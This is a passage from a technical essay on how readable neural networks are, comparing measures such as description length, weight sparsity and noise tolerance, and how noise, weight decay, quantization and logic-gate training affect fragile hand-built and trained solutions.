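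| Weight norm | The square root of the sum of the squared entries |
| Description length | The bits needed to write down the connections and every digit of the weights |
| Tolerance | How far the weights can move before the answers change |

Tolerance belongs on this list because a weight that can move a long way needs few digits.

### Two symmetry detectors

The measures can favour different solutions to the 1986 task of deciding whether a row of bits reads the same in both directions. Threshold units can solve this task in two simple ways.

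The place-value network is a whole-number version of the 1986 solution. For six bits, one of its two hidden units has weights 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4 and a bias of −0.5. The other has the same bias and the opposite weights. The output unit has weights of −1 and a bias of 0.5, so it stays on unless a hidden unit turns on.

The gate network compares each mirrored pair of bits using two hidden units, each with weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. One turns on when the pair is 1 and 0, and the other when it is 0 and 1. The output unit works as before.

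Every unit in both networks has a margin of 0.5. Their scores for rows of six and 64 bits are:

| Measure | Place-value, 6 bits | Gates, 6 bits | Place-value, 64 bits | Gates, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17 | 49 | 133 | 4,225 |
| Non-zero weights and biases | 17 | 25 | 133 | 257 |
| Distinct values | 8 | 4 | 66 | 4 |
| Weight norm | 9.3 | 4.4 | 5 billion | 14.4 |
| Description length in bits | 149 | 225 | 4,905 | 2,697 |
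| Error that all weights can have at once | 3.4% | 20% | 1 part in 17 billion | 20% |

The bit counts use the same code for fractions as the description-length counting networks. The gate network also needs a few bits per connection to specify which input it comes from. The place-value network doesn't need these bits because it connects every hidden unit to every input.

The number of parameters and the number of non-zero weights favour the place-value network at both lengths. The number of distinct values, the norm and the tolerance favour the gate network. Description length switches from favouring the place-value network to favouring the gate network at 28 bits, because each further pair of bits adds longer numbers to the place-value network but the same eight short numbers to the gate network.

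At six bits both networks are readable. At 64 bits only the gate network still works in float32.

The number of distinct values and the norm can still mislead. A formula that stores a whole dataset in one number has only one distinct value. Dividing all the weights and biases of the place-value network's hidden units by a million would lower its norm without changing its answers in exact arithmetic, but the margins would be a million times smaller. Conversely, the exact counting LSTM has a large norm only because its gates are deep in saturation, where the precise weights hardly matter.

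Tolerance avoids these errors but detects only one kind of obscurity. A large network with many redundant units can tolerate a lot of noise even if no one can explain how it works.

### Tolerance as a volume

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, has a more general version of tolerance. It uses the volume V(ε) of the region of weight settings whose loss is within ε of a given solution's loss. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

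Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the other weight can take any value, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ is 1/2. A network with d weights has λ = d/2 at an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. Neural networks can have a much lower λ because many combinations of weights compute the same function.

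Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to the number of bits that each weight needs. Rounding the weights to a grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume h^d. If a cell has to be no larger than the region of good solutions, the bits per weight come to about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

The argument is informal, since a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, narrow region.

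The coefficient also leaves out the steepness of the valley, which matters for networks that depend on precise weights. If the loss is (aw)², the region has a width of 2√ε/a, and λ is 1/2 whatever a is. The weight needs about 30 more bits when a is one billion than when a is 1. A weight that has to be correct to nine digits can therefore have the same local learning coefficient as one that can be off by 20%. Telling them apart requires comparing the volumes at a fixed ε.

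Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. For much of training, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

This is good evidence that the estimates track compressibility in these models, but the fit is less impressive than it looks, partly because both quantities rise during training and would correlate even without a direct connection. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, rather than for the number of levels itself, though the two relationships are hard to tell apart over a short range. Urdshals and colleagues add that the estimates depend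 on the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true coefficients. They did not examine whether the more compressible models were easier to understand.

### Transformers with few non-zero weights

There is direct evidence about the readability of networks with few non-zero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

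The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that still does the task when all others are frozen at their average activations. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. Two units in the first layer read the opening mark. One detects a mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string.

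Widening the weight tables while keeping the same number of non-zero weights lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. The number of parameters is a misleading measure here, as it is for the gate network, whose tables are mostly zeros. But wider tables also allow more ways to place the non-zero weights, so their positions can hold information that a count of non-zero weights doesn't measure.

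Zeros also help a reader because dense networks may contain interference weights. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, describes these as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour. A large one can suggest a function that does not exist.

The price is high. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

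Sparse networks can also rely on the exact size of a number. One circuit decides whether a Python list is nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so deeper nesting gives a larger average. Another head compares this average with a fixed attention sink, and its softmax acts as the threshold. The OpenAI researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The complete model made these errors, as did dense models of similar ability.

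They also tried restricting every activation in a circuit to two values. This often worked, but the results were noisy, and it generally worked less well in models with fewer non-zero weights. One possible reason is that a network with fewer connections has to send more information through each of them.

### Can single weights be explained?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the transformer's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. The function might, for example, pick out words like "called" and "shouted".

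To check a function, they restored the weight only where the function applied. An explanation passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage, if restoring the weight everywhere else repaired at most 25%, and if the function applied to no more than half of the text. It then had to hold up on ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse transformer | 15.0% |
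| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters, dense | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, where sparsity raised the share of non-zero weights with a reliable explanation of this kind about sixfold. Still, more than four-fifths of the non-zero weights in the sparse models have none. The explanations also cover only when a weight matters, not why it has its particular value.

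Small circuits can also mislead. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced OpenAI's result that sparse models have smaller circuits, then applied the same search to a meaningless task. The circuit had to continue a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Training would not have taught the model this rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

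Drori also found units that changed their role, including one that responded to male names in the complete model but to female names in the circuit. Layer normalization contributed to the problem because removing most units shrinks the vector, and the final normalization then enlarges whatever is left. A few weak signals can therefore decide the answer. Circuits became much larger when Drori held the normalization divisors at their original values. He set the removed units to zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their averages, and he thinks OpenAI's choice may produce more faithful circuits. His criticism concerns the search for circuits and leaves open whether sparse training makes the model itself more readable.

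Pruning an ordinary network after training does not seem to bring the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a vision transformer, retrained it, and searched for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. On average, the circuits contained 15.0% of the units in the original network and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned networks. The pruned networks' circuits had three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer.

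Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their networks equally well, and limited how much layer normalization could amplify the remaining signals. Without that limit, the pruned networks' circuits would have looked smaller. The number of non-zero weights is therefore a better guide to readability when training restricts that number from early on than when weights are removed afterwards.

### From hidden states to Python

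A stricter test of readability is whether a computer can turn a network into an ordinary program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that does this for small recurrent networks. It works in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task with perfect accuracy.
2. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
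3. It runs the network on many inputs and looks for a pattern in the hidden states. Tight clusters can represent combinations of bits, and a regular grid can represent whole numbers.
4. It tabulates how these bits or numbers change at each step and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

In one dimension, the grid search is simple. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The states are therefore 1.5 × k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5.

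For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represent the output bit and the carry. MIPS produced a program with the same carry rule as the 1986 design. In total, it solved 32 of 62 tasks:

| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Binary addition | Addition in bases 3 to 7 |
| Parity of all bits so far | Parity of the last four bits |
| Running total | Running maximum and minimum |
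| Addition modulo 3 | Addition modulo 4 to 8 |
| Whether the last two numbers are equal | Majority, balanced brackets |

Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that a network had learned with 100% accuracy, and always used the smallest network they could find. Conversion still failed for almost half of these networks. In some, noise and curvature distorted the grid, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no short formula fitted. Others, including the majority networks, stored information in continuous values. The networks may still be readable, since many conversions only just failed and a person might do better, but small size and perfect accuracy were not enough for this method.

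The second step, the change of coordinates, can make the resulting program easier to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a correct program with five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. One of its lines computes b − c − d − e + x + 480. With the step, the program stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them up. Both programs give the same answers and use a state of the same size, so the difference comes entirely from how the network's coordinates are arranged.

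Most of these measures depend on the coordinates used for the hidden state. Changing the coordinates can alter the number of non-zero weights, the number of distinct weight values, the norm and the description length without changing what the network computes. A score for the trained weights may therefore be a poor guide to the simplest equivalent network.

### What the signs leave out

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) read networks from even less information, using only whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. They trained small networks on logical formulas such as "x₃ and x₆, or x₂ and x₄". To compute "x₃ and x₆", a network gives both inputs positive weights to the same group of hidden units, each of which calculates roughly ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Inputs joined by "and" therefore have matching patterns of signs.

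Adler and colleagues recovered complete formulas from these patterns without running the networks. The groups can share units as long as they do not overlap much. When a formula has too many terms, the groups no longer fit and accuracy breaks down. Most of the results are for networks with one hidden layer, and all the tasks are logical or close to it.

This method would work on the symmetry detector built from gates but fail on the one with place-value weights. Replacing the weights 4, 2 and 1 with their signs leaves a network that compares only the number of ones in each half, so it would accept 100010, which is not symmetric. A reader can ignore the sizes of the weights only if the network stores no information in them.

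### Description length and its code

Description length has the strongest case of the six measures because it counts connections, extra units and digits together. In the counting experiments, it preserved exact networks that the usual penalties lost. However, the number of bits depends on the encoding used.

If the code for the six-bit symmetry detectors first lists the distinct values and then refers to them by short labels, the gate network takes 118 bits and the place-value network 123, which reverses the ranking in the table. A code that can express "each weight is double the last" would keep the place-value network's description short for inputs of any length.

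Information theory only partly helps in choosing a measure. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a given function differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the function. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses this result to define description lengths for transformers, which are close to optimal when the models and datasets are large. For networks as small as the symmetry detectors, the constant could easily exceed the difference between their description lengths.

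The same paper presents a version of description length with a usable gradient, so an ordinary optimiser can minimise it. Each weight becomes a range of values instead of an exact number, and a wide range takes fewer bits to describe. Weights near a few shared values also take fewer bits, and training can move those values. The objective therefore rewards networks that tolerate imprecise weights and reuse similar ones. On an algorithmic task, it favoured a simple hand-made transformer that generalised well. Standard optimisers failed to find such a solution from random starting weights, even with the gradient to follow.

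A short description is also not necessarily clear or complete. Massalin's four-instruction program is short but hard to understand. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, minimising description length shortened a network for a small fragment of English from 870 bits to 414, but the shorter network gave zero probability to at least one correct word in the test set.

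Even so, there is a practical reason to distrust parts a network does not need. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many examples it takes to prove that a circuit of threshold gates is correct, knowing only how many gates and layers it may have. Some circuits need relatively few, but if the circuit might contain one gate more than necessary, the number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

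The 64-bit gate detector shows why. One extra hidden unit with weights of 1 and −1 can recognise a single symmetric row and switch the output off. The network is then wrong for one row out of 2^64, about 18 billion billion, and random tests would almost certainly miss the error. Anyone who reads the weights would notice the extra unit, because it has 64 connections and the others have two. In the code used for the table, those 64 weights alone add 448 bits.

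## What noise, weight decay and quantization do to fragile solutions

Few people train networks to minimise description length, because the search is slow. Noise, weight decay and quantization take less computation and also affect solutions that depend on exact numbers. Some training methods add random noise to the weights or activations. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which for plain gradient descent is equivalent to an L2 penalty. Quantization rounds the weights to a small number of levels, usually to save memory.

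All three can make a network more robust, meaning that its answers survive small changes to its weights or activations, but not necessarily more readable. The practices also affect the four numerical tricks differently:

| Pressure | Saturation | Many digits in one number | Exact boundary | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise in proportion to each weight | Little effect | Limits the number of digits | Shifts the boundary | Leaves a remainder that grows with the terms |
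| Activation noise | Encourages it | Hides the lowest digits, unless larger weights enlarge them | Causes errors near the boundary | Hides small differences, unless larger weights enlarge them |
| Weight decay | Opposes it, unless normalization follows | Opposes large place values but not extra digits | Little direct effect | Opposes large terms |
| Quantization | Leaves it intact | Removes the smallest place values | Moves the boundary to the nearest available position | Preserves it if matching weights round alike |

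### Weight noise and the digits of a weight

Suppose that each training step adds a small random error to every weight wᵢ. The errors are independent, with mean 0 and variance σᵢ². Expanding the loss L to second order and averaging over the errors gives

average loss ≈ L(w) + ½ · Σ σᵢ² · ∂²L/∂wᵢ²

The first-order terms disappear because the errors average to zero. The remaining term depends on the second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves as one weight changes. If the loss is (aw)², the second derivative is 2a², and noise with variance σ² adds a²σ² to the average loss. Raising a from 1 to 1,000 makes the added loss a million times larger, and the weight then needs about ten more binary digits. Training with weight noise therefore favours weights that work without many correct digits.

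The 1986 symmetry detector depends on precise weights. In its whole-number version, one hidden unit has the weights 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4, which cancel on a symmetric row. If each weight has an independent relative error with standard deviation s, the sum is no longer exactly 0 when all six inputs are on. Its variance is 2 × (4² + 2² + 1²) × s² = 42s², so its standard deviation is about 6.5s. An asymmetric row can produce a sum only 1 away from 0, so the error in the sum has to stay well below 1.

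| Detector | Largest weight | Standard deviation of the remainder | Noise at which three standard deviations reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-value, 3 pairs | 4 | 6.5s | 5% |
| Place-value, 10 pairs | 512 | 836s | 0.04% |
| One gate, for any number of pairs | 1 | 1.4s | 24% |

A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would halve all three tolerances. In the place-value detector, each additional pair roughly doubles the remainder, so the tolerance falls by about one binary digit. A hidden unit in the gate version compares only one pair, so its tolerance stays the same as pairs are added.

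The calculation assumes noise proportional to each weight. If the noise has a fixed size, multiplying all the weights and biases in a network of threshold units by 100 makes the noise 100 times smaller relative to them, without changing the network's answers. Fixed-size noise therefore needs to be combined with a penalty on large weights.

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, derived both costs from a single measure of information. They replaced each weight with a bell curve of mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let training adjust both numbers. A sender and a receiver agree on another bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation σₚ, as the code for weights. The cost of one noisy weight is then

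ln(σₚ/σ) + (σ² − σₚ² + μ²)/(2σₚ²)

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. With σₚ = 1 and μ = 0.5, a weight takes 9.4 bits if σ is 0.001, 2.8 bits if σ is 0.1, and 0.6 bits if σ is 0.5.

A noisy weight doesn't need extra bits, even though the sender has to transmit a precise value for it. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick that value from the bell curve. Once the receiver has the weights and the network's errors on the training examples, it can work out the correct outputs, repeat the training and recover the same bell curve. It can then reconstruct the random bits that picked the value. Those bits could have carried another message, so the sender subtracts them from the number counted for the weight.

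If every weight has the same tiny σ, only the μ² term varies and the formula reduces to weight decay. Weight decay is a crude form of description length that penalizes a weight's size but ignores its precision. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits".

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a network with 521 weights that predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules from only 105 training examples. Its test error was 0.286, on a scale where guessing the average scores 1. The same network scored 0.967 without any penalty and 0.317 at best with carefully tuned weight decay. A penalised linear model did almost as well as the method, at 0.291, although Hinton and van Camp used the test data to choose its penalty. The network's final weights formed three fairly sharp clusters, which makes them shorter to describe but does not explain what the hidden units detect.

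In Hinton and van Camp's experiment, the network with the lowest total description length did no better than guessing the average. All its weights except the output bias were equal and negative. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the description-length principle or for their version of it. To avoid it, they started the weight penalty at 5% of its proper strength and raised it gradually. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later made description-length losses usable for most network designs and added a simple rule for pruning weights.

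### Activation noise and saturation

Noise in a unit's weighted sum hardly changes the output when the unit is saturated. If a tanh unit's sum is 0, an error of 0.5 in either direction moves its output to −0.46 or 0.46. If the sum is 4, the same error leaves the output between 0.9982 and 0.9998. Training can therefore protect a unit from noise by pushing its weighted sum far from zero.

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) studied recurrent networks of 20 tanh units and found that a typical unit's activation ranged from −1 to 1 without noise but stayed at the two ends with it. They also used an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded units towards 0, where noise does the most damage. To keep the penalty and the noise from working against each other, they multiplied the noise by the unit's previous activation,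 so a unit at 0 received none.

The tasks were nine regular languages, the kind that finite-state machines can recognise, and addition in bases 2 and 4. In one language, an odd run of b's must never follow an odd run of a's. Only four of the 20 units were active on this task, and their activations formed eight tight clusters. The current cluster and the input symbol together determined the next cluster. Treating the clusters as states gave a finite-state machine, and merging equivalent states reduced it to five states, the minimum for this language. Oliva and Lago-Fernández could reduce the trained networks to the smallest machine for every task.

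In the base-4 adder, six units were active and only one sent its output back to the recurrent layer. That unit presumably stores the carry, the only information the network has to keep between digits.

They then tested 20 networks per task on strings of a million symbols, after training them on strings of at most 100. Accuracy stayed at 100% throughout for the two languages they plotted. When they disturbed the activations, the network returned to the correct clusters within a few steps.

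These networks were robust and readable, which makes them the clearest success for noise. However, the L1 penalty probably helped switch off the other units. The long-string comparison used a standard LSTM, which began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on one of the languages. The same tanh network without noise would have been a better control. The tasks also suit saturated units, because each needs only a few states.

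Noise has a much harsher effect on tasks that need unlimited memory. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that, under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of noise prevents a network with bounded activations from recognising any non-regular language. This rules out the sigmoid network that counts aⁿbⁿ by shrinking and growing a stored number, because the noise eventually exceeds the differences that encode n. However, every regular language over two symbols has a recurrent network that recognises it without error as long as the noise stays below some limit.

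Noise also limits how much data the weights can store. For feedforward sigmoid networks with noisy activations, Maass and Orponen proved that the VC dimension has an upper bound that does not depend on the network's size beyond its first hidden layer.

Unbounded noise is worse still. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that under Gaussian noise, a recurrent network's answer on long strings can depend reliably only on the last few symbols. It cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. This is compatible with the perfect accuracy Oliva and Lago-Fernández reported on a task that required remembering the first symbol of a million, because the theorem covers strings of every length. If a stored bit is six standard deviations from flipping, the chance of a flip is about one in a billion per step, which adds up to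 0.1% over a million steps and makes a flip almost certain on long enough strings.

Feedforward networks avoid this problem because they have a fixed number of steps. Maass and Sontag showed that multiplying all the weights and thresholds by a large enough factor protects any feedforward circuit of threshold gates, without adding a gate. This works for both the place-value symmetry detector and the version built from gates, so activation noise of a fixed size can produce saturation without removing the place-value code.

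### Weight decay and the scale of the weights

Weight decay works against saturation because it penalizes large weights. The AND gate with weights of 20 and a bias of −30 has a sum of squares of 1,700, compared with 4.25 for the less sharp version with weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5. Unless the sharper output reduces the error enough to offset the larger penalty, training settles on smaller weights and a less sharp output.

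Weight decay has almost no effect on the number of digits in a weight. Weights of 0.5 and 0.4998713 incur nearly the same penalty, and according to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, small but precise weights can "smuggle" information past it.

The same work started gradient descent from a nearly perfect network for balanced brackets, with a test loss 0.8% above the optimum. Training increased this gap to 1.0% without a penalty, 4.4% with an L2 penalty and 5.0% with an L1 penalty. Both penalties had a coefficient of 1, so a smaller coefficient might have done less damage. For the exact LSTM counter, Lan and colleagues report that early stopping and dropout did not make the correct solution an optimum either. Dropout is another form of activation noise because it randomly switches off units during training.

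When normalization follows a layer, weight decay no longer limits what the layer can compute. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, gives a short proof. Normalization divides a layer's outputs by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the layer's weights by α leaves the network's function y unchanged:

y(αw) = y(w)

Training can therefore shrink the weights to lower the L2 penalty without changing the function the network computes. With layer normalization, this holds only if the whole weight matrix is scaled by the same factor, and even then only approximately, because of the small constant ε in the divisor.

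Weight decay changes how fast the network learns. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so a step twice as large changes weights half as large, and their relative change is four times as big. For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the chosen rate and ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights. Without weight decay, the weights tend to grow and learning slows down.

In van Laarhoven's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, combinations of penalty and learning rate with the same effective rate had roughly the same test error. When he reset the norm of the weights to 1 after every step, the penalty's strength hardly mattered unless it was very large. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that without weight decay, the effective rate in one image network fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. In networks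 with batch normalization, a version that computes its divisor from many examples at once, the schedule of effective rates explained nearly all of weight decay's benefit.

Small weights in a normalized network are not evidence of a simple or robust function, because normalization can compensate for them. Layer normalization did this in Hahn and Rofin's parity transformers.

### When rounding stops a network from generalising

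Weight decay also has a reputation for producing general solutions in small arithmetic networks. Without it, a network that has memorised its training examples often never reaches the delayed generalisation known as grokking. One explanation is that weight decay favours simpler solutions. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the failure to rounding in the softmax that produces the network's output probabilities.

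Once a network gets every training example right, doubling all its output scores lowers the loss without changing any answer, so training keeps enlarging the scores. If the correct score exceeds the only other score by 17, softmax adds 1 and e^−17, or about 0.00000004, and float32 rounds the total to exactly 1. The loss on that example becomes 0, and so does the gradient for the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In float64, it would happen at a gap of about 37.

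A network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on addition modulo 113 with 40% of all pairs and no weight decay, stayed at chance accuracy on the test set. With more training data, it began to generalise, then stopped just as softmax collapse set in. This happened later in float64 than in float32. In a separate run, setting the gradient for the correct answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is strong evidence that the missing gradient causes the failure.

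Two changes led to generalisation without weight decay:

- StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with x + 1 for scores of 0 or more and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. For scores of 17 and 0, the ratio between the two terms falls from 24 million to 18, so rounding no longer removes the smaller one.
- A modified optimiser called ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, which mostly enlarges the scores. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long period of memorisation first.

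With StableMax, the norm of the weights grew substantially while the network generalised. A network can therefore generalise on these tasks without small weights, and Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay helps mainly by keeping the scores from growing.

Saturation hinders training here, whereas it was part of the solution in many of the hand-coded networks. High accuracy on new pairs shows that the networks learned a general rule, but not whether a person could read that rule more easily from weights trained with StableMax or ⊥Grad than from weights trained with decay.

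### Quantization and the spare digits

A common form of quantization spaces its levels evenly across the range of the weights. With 15 levels, which fit in four bits, rounding changes the saturated AND gate's weights from 20 to 21.4 and leaves its bias at −30. The gate still computes AND correctly, with an output above 0.99999 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.0002 otherwise.

The place-value detector for ten pairs needs weights from 1 to 512. Quantizing them to eight bits puts the levels about 4 apart, so the weights of 1 and 2 round to 0 and the detector ignores two of the ten pairs. A symmetric row still cancels exactly, because opposite weights such as 512 and −512 round to opposite values. Random noise disrupts cancellation more than rounding does, because it changes the two weights independently.

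Ternary networks allow each weight only three values. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) uses a rule that divides each weight by the average size s of the weights in its layer, limits the result to between −1 and 1, rounds it and multiplies by s. For the three-pair detector, s is 7/3, and the weights 4, 2 and 1 become s, s and 0. The detector now wrongly accepts 16 of the 64 rows, including 100010, and its accuracy of 75% is worse than always answering "not symmetric". The gate version's weights are already 1, 0 and −1, so the rule only multiplies them by a common factor, and the biases can be scaled by the same factor.

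Quantization-aware training also takes the rounding into account. The computer keeps a precise copy of each weight but calculates the network's output with the rounded one. Since rounding has no useful slope, it computes the gradient as if there were no rounding and applies it to the precise copy. A weight near the midpoint between two levels may then flip back and forth. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) lists this as a cause of unstable training at very low precision. However, *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) reports that weight oscillations were enough to preserve performance after quantization on small image tasks.

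The precise copies of the weights can become useless on their own. The ternary language model produced gibberish when it used its precise weights, with rounding switched off in all 186 affected layers. Anyone who studied those weights would be studying a different function from the one the model computes.

Primozic repeatedly rounded the weights of his binary adder, which was an informal version of the same process. The rounding made the network easier to read and left its place-value code intact.

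Quantization can also change the apparent reasons for a network's answers. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi and Rahman (2026) compared explanations of classifiers' decisions before and after rounding the weights and found that accuracy was not a reliable sign that the explanations had stayed the same.

### Networks of trainable logic gates

A ternary network still computes weighted sums. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen et al., 2022) replaces these sums with logic gates such as AND and XOR. Each unit has two inputs, which are chosen at random and then fixed, and training selects one of the 16 possible two-input gates for it. The trained networks can classify more than a million handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

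To make the selection trainable, the method gives each gate a smooth formula that matches it when the inputs are 0 or 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit has 16 scores, which a softmax turns into shares, and it outputs the average of the 16 formulas weighted by those shares. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest share.

During training, a network whose units are mixtures of logic gates can still use numerical tricks. A unit that is half AND and half OR outputs (a + b)/2. If a second such unit combines this with another input, c, the result is a/4 + b/4 + c/2, which gives c twice the weight of either a or b. A chain of these units can build a place-value code, but keeping only one gate per unit destroys it.

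This last step does cost accuracy, though no one has shown that lost place-value codes are the reason. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, put the loss at 3% and found that almost half of the gates in a network for CIFAR-10 went unused. They added random noise to the 16 scores during training and let each unit use only the gate that came out on top. For the gradient, they used the smooth average. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a variance of π²/6. Dividing the noisy scores by a number τ before the softmax gives, to second order,

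average loss ≈ L + π²/(12τ²) · (sum of the second derivatives)

This is the weight-noise formula with σ² = π²/(6τ²). The approximation is meant for large τ, but the noise has its strongest effect when τ is small, so the formula is only a rough guide. In the experiments, the estimated curvature did fall as τ decreased. The method cut the gap between the smooth and the final network by 98%, made training 4.5 times faster and left no gates unused.

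The result was more robust to discretization, but the default network has 12 layers of 256,000 gates, about three million in total. Knowing exactly what each gate does doesn't give a reader a short account of how the network recognises a picture. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) addresses the discretization gap differently, by fixing gates during training once the predicted effect on the task is safe.

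Later work tries to make the logic easier to read. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) extracts the learned rules and simplifies them with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) restricts training to ReLU networks that exactly compute combinations of AND, XOR and OR. The restriction has a drawback, and *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes logic networks as "easier to trust but harder to improve".

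Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, trained much smaller circuits that each cell of a grid uses to update itself from its neighbours. One circuit, trained to turn random cells into a checkerboard, used 22 gates, not counting those that only pass on an input. Removing the gates with no connection to the output left five. The circuit also worked on a larger grid than in training and repaired the pattern after damage, so this small solution was robust. Another version, trained with only 60% of the cells updating at each step, recovered from damage with consistently fewer errors, which is evidence that it was robust, though not that it was readable.

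A third circuit learned Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell is alive at the next step if it has three live neighbours, or if it is alive now and has two. Miotti and colleagues trained it on all 512 possible arrangements of a cell and its neighbours, and it got every one right. The circuit doesn't depend on margins or numerical precision that could be lost. It uses 336 gates, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.
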